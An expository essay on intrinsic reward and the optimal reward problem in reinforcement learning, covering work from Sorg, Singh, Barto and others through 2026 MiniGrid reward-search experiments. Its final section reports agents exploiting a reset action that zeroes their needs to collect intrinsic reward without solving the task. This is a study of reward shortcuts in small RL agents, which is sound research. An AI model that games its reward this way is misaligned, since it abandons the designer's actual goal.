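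An agent's lifespan also affects which reward function is best. Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), describes an agent that could eat worms, worth 0.04 each to its designer, or use them as bait to catch fish worth 1 each. The agent needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. For lives between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward function rewarded the agent for worms and penalized it for fish, the reverse of the designer's preferences, because the agent would have had too little time to benefit from learning to fish. From 26,000 steps on, the best function rewarded fish and penalized worms. With fitness-based reward, fishing became worthwhile only when lives reached about 40,000 steps.

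A reward function fitted closely to one agent may suit others badly. Booth et al. (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, confirmed in experiments that people can overfit a reward function to a particular learning algorithm and its settings. There is some evidence to the contrary from Sorg and colleagues, who tested the reward function they had found for the dark room in a grid with a powerful fan, where the agent's model went wrong for a different reason. It did nearly as well as the one they had found for the fan, and more than twice as well as fitness-based reward. However, they used the same agent in both environments, so they did not test whether the reward function works for a new agent.

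### Why shaping rewards are not enough

Designers already had a way of adding rewards to help an agent learn, called shaping. It can go wrong. Sorg recounts an experiment in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle got extra reward for moving towards its goal but no penalty for moving away, and it rode in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and the agent receives

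$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$. With $\gamma$ close to 1, going from a potential of 2 to a potential of 5 earns about 3, and going back costs about 3, so riding in circles gains nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that rewards of this form leave the optimal policy unchanged, and that any other form may change it unless the designer knows more about the environment.

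Shaping rewards can speed up learning, but their effect wears off. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for a Q-learning agent they are equivalent to adding each state's potential to the starting estimates, which later learning gradually overwrites. In Boxes, the effect would have to last through 10,000 steps without food to help. The foraging bird has a different problem, because it already follows the best policy according to its model, which is to return to an empty corridor, and a shaping reward would not change that policy. Singh and colleagues concluded that a bounded agent may need rewards that change its behaviour permanently.

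### The same argument in economics

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, had reached a similar conclusion without any learning agents. They asked why people care about food and sex when only descendants count in evolution. In their model, an agent makes a single choice, such as whether to eat something that is risky to get. Eating changes its chance of surviving to reproduce by a true amount $\Delta$, which the agent estimates as $\delta$. Surviving to reproduce is worth 1 to the agent, and eating is worth $y$ in itself, so it eats if $y + \delta$ is greater than zero. The value of $y$ that makes the agent fittest satisfies

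$$\mathbb{E}\{\Delta \mid \delta = -y\} = 0$$

When the agent is undecided, the two choices should in fact be equally good on average. Eating should have no value of its own ($y = 0$) only if the agent is right on average when it estimates that eating makes no difference.

In one of their examples, the agent knows its exact chance of success if it eats, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If it doesn't eat, the chance is always one in three, but the agent's information about this is useless. When the two options look equal to the agent, eating is better by 1/6 on average. Setting $y$ to 1/3 corrects this error as well as any single fixed value can.

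The value that evolution gives an activity therefore depends on what the agent doesn't understand about it, and an important activity may need no value of its own. An agent that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need to enjoy courtship. Samuelson and Swinkels think it would be much harder for evolution to supply the missing knowledge instead. A mutation can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, but giving it an understanding of vitamin A would take many changes to the brain.

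Their agent misjudges its chances, as the bird with the faulty model does, but it doesn't learn. They cite a 2001 argument by the economist Arthur Robson that is closer to the Hungry-Thirsty experiment. An animal in a new environment has to find out which foods are good for it, and it has too few offspring to learn this from how many it produces. If certain nutrients are rewarding in themselves, the animal can learn something from every meal.

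## Barto's 2013 review and later tests of its claims

If eating and playing are both rewarding because they helped an animal's ancestors reproduce, it is hard to say what makes one reward extrinsic and the other intrinsic. Singh and colleagues concluded in 2010 that the two differ only in degree. Barto developed this claim in the 2013 chapter and explained what it implies about curiosity.

### A matter of degree

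On this view, rewards lie on a continuum according to how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to evolutionary success. Eating is near the extrinsic end. Play is near the intrinsic end because its benefits come late and are uncertain. A young animal may learn nothing useful from a game, or may never need what it learns. Singh and colleagues compare play with sex, which affects an animal's number of descendants much more directly. They add that even sex only makes descendants more likely, so strictly speaking every primary reward is intrinsic.

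Barto compares the two ends of the continuum to basic and applied research. Vannevar Bush argued in a 1945 report to the US president that scientists do basic research without practical ends in mind, but practical applications later depend on it. Someone watching an afternoon's work in a laboratory might not know which kind of research it was. Barto thinks intrinsically motivated behaviour is equally hard to identify out of context. Berlyne had described play as behaviour with no biological function that we can clearly recognize, which is what we would expect if the function is real but remote.

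Directness is harder to measure than this suggests, as the group's own experiments show. In Boxes, an agent that opened a box could eat on the next step, whereas in Hungry-Thirsty an agent that drank still had to walk to the food. Opening a box should be more extrinsic than drinking, yet Singh and colleagues treated it as play and the reward for water as extrinsic. When the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life, opening one was thousands of steps away from a meal. An activity's place on the continuum therefore depends on the environment, and the everyday labels match that place only loosely. Barto still finds the psychologists' definition of intrinsic motivation adequate for most purposes.

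### A means for evolution, an end for the animal

Barto explains the origin of intrinsic reward by analogy with secondary reward. A cat learns to find the sound of a tin-opener rewarding because the sound predicts food. Natural selection made food itself rewarding to cats because, over many generations, eating predicted reproductive success. Exploring became rewarding in the same way as food, although its connection with reproduction is less direct.

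The analogy no longer holds when the prediction fails. A cat can learn that the tin-opener has stopped bringing food, and the sound then loses its appeal. But the cat can't learn that exploring has stopped leading to descendants, because its brain never receives a reward signal for its number of descendants, so only later generations could stop finding exploration rewarding.

Curiosity therefore evolved because it helped animals reproduce, but an individual animal explores as an end in itself. Barto, Singh and Lewis state in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that the reason an animal explores is not that exploring predicted primary reward earlier in its life. Similarly, eating helps a cat reproduce, but a hungry cat eats because it wants food.

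An animal can also explore to get something else. A rat that once found food behind a door may look behind other doors for more. This part of its exploration comes from secondary reward.

Curiosity also needs no learning mechanism of its own, as Schmidhuber pointed out in 1991. Only the critic has to be different. Barto notes that the critic can use a robot's current policy, value function and model of the world, as well as its memories and beliefs, to help determine reward signals.

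Barto also thinks reinforcement learning suits curiosity because the agent tries to maximize reward. Hull's drives work more like a thermostat, which stops once the temperature is right. A. H. Klopf, who strongly influenced Barto, argued in 1972 that organisms aim for a maximum rather than a balance. In Barto's example, a search for a particular web page ends when you find it, but a search for the best-tasting wine could continue until you have tried them all. A maximizing agent stays active even when it lacks nothing. A designer can still use drives to generate the reward signal, because the learning rule works with any source of reward.

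### Disputes over what makes a reward intrinsic

Schmidhuber holds that curiosity serves to improve the agent's model of the world. Barto is convinced that control mattered more than prediction in the evolution of cognition. An agent that learns skills needs models of only the parts of the world that each skill involves. Barto expects Schmidhuber to reply that control results from trying to predict better, and leaves the question for the future.

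The experiment with the foraging bird gives Barto's position a little support. Rewarding the bird for actions it hadn't tried recently greatly increased the number of worms it ate, even though its model of where to find them stayed wrong. But the researchers didn't test a reward for better predictions, so the experiment can't show which kind of reward works best. Barto doubts that any single principle explains all intrinsic motivation.

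Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, who work on curious robots, proposed in 2007 that a reward is intrinsic when it depends on how a situation compares with what the agent already knows. This definition includes rewards for novelty and surprise but not for food. Barto accepts that typical intrinsic rewards are like this, and he explains it by arguing that evolution can only build in rewards for things that stay much the same from one generation to the next. Habitats change, but each generation inherits much the same mechanisms for remembering and predicting, so a reward for novelty can be useful almost anywhere.

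Singh and colleagues consider this dependence on the internal environment typical of intrinsic reward, but they don't define intrinsic reward by it. The reward for opening boxes depended on hunger and the state of the boxes, and did not change as the boxes became familiar. It would therefore not be intrinsic under Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition, although the agent's behaviour looks like play.

Baldassarre (2011), in *What are intrinsic motivations?*, distinguishes extrinsic from intrinsic motivations more sharply, by their biological function. Extrinsic motivations guide an animal to learn behaviour that directly increases its fitness, while intrinsic motivations lead it to acquire knowledge and skills that increase fitness only later. Extrinsic learning signals come from events that involve the regulation of the body, such as its energy supply, and intrinsic ones come from events within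 the brain.

Barto's chapter does not discuss this proposal. Barto and Baldassarre agree that intrinsic rewards bring benefits later, but they differ over whether there is a boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. Some evidence Barto reviews makes it hard to draw a boundary based on the source of the signal. Animals eagerly eat food that does nothing obvious for their bodily needs, and its temperature and texture affect how much they eat. But if Baldassarre is right about the brain, the two kinds of reward could have distinct mechanisms even if their usefulness varies by degree.

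The philosopher Aaron Sloman made a more basic objection in 2009, arguing that motives can arise without any reward. An animal might be built so that certain situations trigger a goal, which it then pursues without expecting to gain anything. Evolution could keep such a mechanism because the resulting behaviour is useful, so this is another way curiosity could have evolved without being a means to anything for the animal.

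Barto does not mention Sloman but accepts that reward is only part of motivation. Built-in behaviour also matters, and an agent may have several competing goals and need a way to choose between them. He also describes a 1971 experiment in which Sandra Mollenauer trained hungry rats to run along an alley for food. When she tested them after they had eaten, they ran slower immediately, before they could learn that the food was now less rewarding, so their internal state had changed their behaviour directly. A simple Q-learning agent would have had to learn the food's new value by trying it. This objection does not refute the claim that ordinary reward learning can produce curiosity, but that claim does not imply that all curiosity works this way.

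### From search to gradients

Barto's account also predicts that the best reward function for an artificial agent will depend on the range of tasks its designer wants it to do well. Testing this by exhaustive search takes a lot of computation.

In 2010, Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, found a way to improve a reward function during a single life. Their method estimates a gradient, which tells the program how a small change in each part of the reward function would affect the designer's goal. It then changes the reward function in the direction that helps. For an agent that plans ahead, the calculation has two parts:

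$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial \eta} = \frac{\partial U}{\partial \pi}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial \eta}$$

Here $\eta$ (eta) is the set of adjustable numbers in the reward function, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $U$ is its average fitness per step. The first factor on the right is how a change in the policy would affect fitness, and the second is how a change in the reward function would alter the policy. In practice, the program keeps a fading record of how each number influenced the agent's recent actions. When the agent eats a worm, the program adjusts the numbers to make those actions more likely.

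They tested the method in the corridors with the bird and the worms, starting each agent with a fitness-based reward. An agent that could plan six steps ahead gained nothing from the adjustments, because it could always find a route to the worm. Agents that planned fewer steps ahead ate more when the program adjusted their rewards. With a separate reward for every combination of observation and action, agents at every planning depth approached the best possible performance. Another version based rewards on a few features that measured how recently the agent had visited a place or tried an action there. It worked faster for agents that planned three to five steps ahead, but not well enough for those that planned fewer.

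The method could also make up for a bad model. Sorg and colleagues gave some agents a map that left out the walls between the corridors. These agents still reached the best possible performance, though learning took more than ten times as long.

In 2018, Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Singh applied the idea to agents that learn a policy directly by following gradients, according to Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*. The agent adjusts its policy to increase the sum of extrinsic and intrinsic reward. The program then asks whether the new policy earns more extrinsic reward, and adjusts the intrinsic reward accordingly. If $\theta$ (theta) stands for the numbers that determine the policy, the two steps are:

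$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J^{\text{ex+in}}(\theta,\eta)$$

$$\nabla_\eta J^{\text{ex}}(\theta') = \nabla_{\theta'} J^{\text{ex}}(\theta')\;\nabla_\eta \theta'$$

$J^{\text{ex+in}}$ is the expected return from both kinds of reward, and $J^{\text{ex}}$ is the expected return from extrinsic reward alone. The symbol $\nabla$ denotes a gradient, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The second line is the chain rule from calculus. Suppose the policy and the intrinsic reward each have one adjustable number. If raising $\eta$ by 0.1 raises the updated policy number by 0.02, and each unit of that number adds 5 to the extrinsic return, then the change in $\eta$ adds about 0.1 to the extrinsic return.

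This takes much less computation than running whole lives for every candidate, but it can miss rewards whose benefits come late. The childhood in Boxes has no food, so the extrinsic return is zero whatever the agent does. The first factor on the right of the chain rule is then also zero, and the program gets no signal to reward opening boxes. The exhaustive search found that reward because it scored entire lives.

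Gradient methods also differ from evolution because they use the designer's score during the agent's life. The learned intrinsic reward therefore resembles secondary reward in that experience within one life shapes it according to what it leads to. But the agent treats intrinsic reward like any other when it updates its policy.

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues learned intrinsic rewards over many lifetimes instead. Metoyer reports that they found the rewards also worked for other kinds of agents and when the rules of the environment changed. This is evidence that a learned reward can capture something about a set of tasks, and not only make up for one agent's weaknesses.

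### Searched rewards in 2026

Two studies from 2026 searched for rewards in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where an agent interacts with keys, doors and other objects. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba, June 2026) varied the mix of intrinsic rewards as an agent learned. The agent was rewarded for causing any change, for novelty, and for being close to the goal. Four evolutionary algorithms searched for the best schedule for mixing these rewards on each of two tasks.

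On the first task, all four schedules beat the task reward alone, with average scores from 0.672 to 0.744 against 0.668. These differences are small, and Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba did not test their statistical significance. On the second task, only one schedule beat the task reward alone, with 0.902 against 0.871, and two of the others scored 0.266. Each search used only one random starting point, which may explain why some schedules failed when agents started from others. Novelty dominated early in every schedule, whereas infants first discover that they can cause things to happen, according to the account that inspired the study.

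Metoyer, at Northeastern University, tested in October whether a searched reward would help on a new task. The reward worked like Hull's drives. An agent had four needs, which it could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or changing the state of a door or box. Each need $h_k$ started at 0.5, and the intrinsic reward was the fall in the total drive:

$$r = V(h_{\text{before}}) - V(h_{\text{after}}), \qquad V(h) = \sum_k w_k h_k^2$$

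For each need, the search chose a weight $w_k$, how much the event relieved the need, and how fast the need grew back. In the reward that Metoyer selected for the main tests, the weight for picking something up was 0.632. The first pickup reduced that need from 0.5 to zero, so it earned 0.632 × 0.25, or about 0.16. The need never grew back, so later pickups in the same attempt earned nothing.

Metoyer compared 120 candidates from an adaptive search, which concentrates on promising areas, with 120 chosen at random. Each trained agents on two tasks from three random starting points. With further tests of the finalists, the search took 1,560 training runs of about two million steps each. Metoyer then trained 20 new agents with each of five rewards on both tasks and on a third task that the search had never used. The scores are average success rates over the whole of training:

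| Reward added to the task reward | First search task | Second search task | New task | New task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Novelty | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The reward from the adaptive search raised the average score on the new task by 0.452 over the task reward alone, and it also led to higher scores than novelty or the reward from the random search. An agent counted as solving the task only if it succeeded at least 90% of the time near the end of training, so most of these agents had learned to succeed sometimes but not reliably.

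The hand-designed reward did much better on the new task. For that task, Metoyer specified that only picking up a key would relieve the need to handle objects, and only opening the locked door would relieve the need to open doors. The need to open the door also kept growing until the agent opened it. Either difference could explain the result. Metoyer suspects that the searched reward stopped too early, because the agent received it only for the first change to any door and this task has several. On the second search task, where the hand-designed reward counted any object or door, it did much worse than the searched one. No single reward was best on all three tasks, which is consistent with Barto's prediction, though three similar puzzles are a narrow test of it.

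In the last test, Metoyer gave the agent an extra action that set all its needs to zero. This action had not been available during the search. On the first search task, new agents with the reward from the adaptive search scored 0.829 without the action and 0.136 with it, and the number that solved the task fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Agents with no intrinsic reward had scored higher, at 0.286, though Metoyer ran them separately.

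Under the formula, relieving all four needs from their starting level earns about 0.64, the most intrinsic reward the agent can earn in one attempt. Normally, the agent has to explore and handle objects to earn this, which helps it learn the task. The reset was so attractive because it let the agent collect the full amount on its first step. After that, a key or door earned nothing extra. The agents collected 0.637 on average, nearly the full amount.

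Barto places the critic outside the agent, but this doesn't prevent the problem, because he also allows an agent's actions to affect its internal environment, for example by releasing a hormone. The reset was an action of this kind. A search can favour rewards that resist such shortcuts only if the shortcuts are available during the search, so Metoyer recommends including any that designers can foresee.
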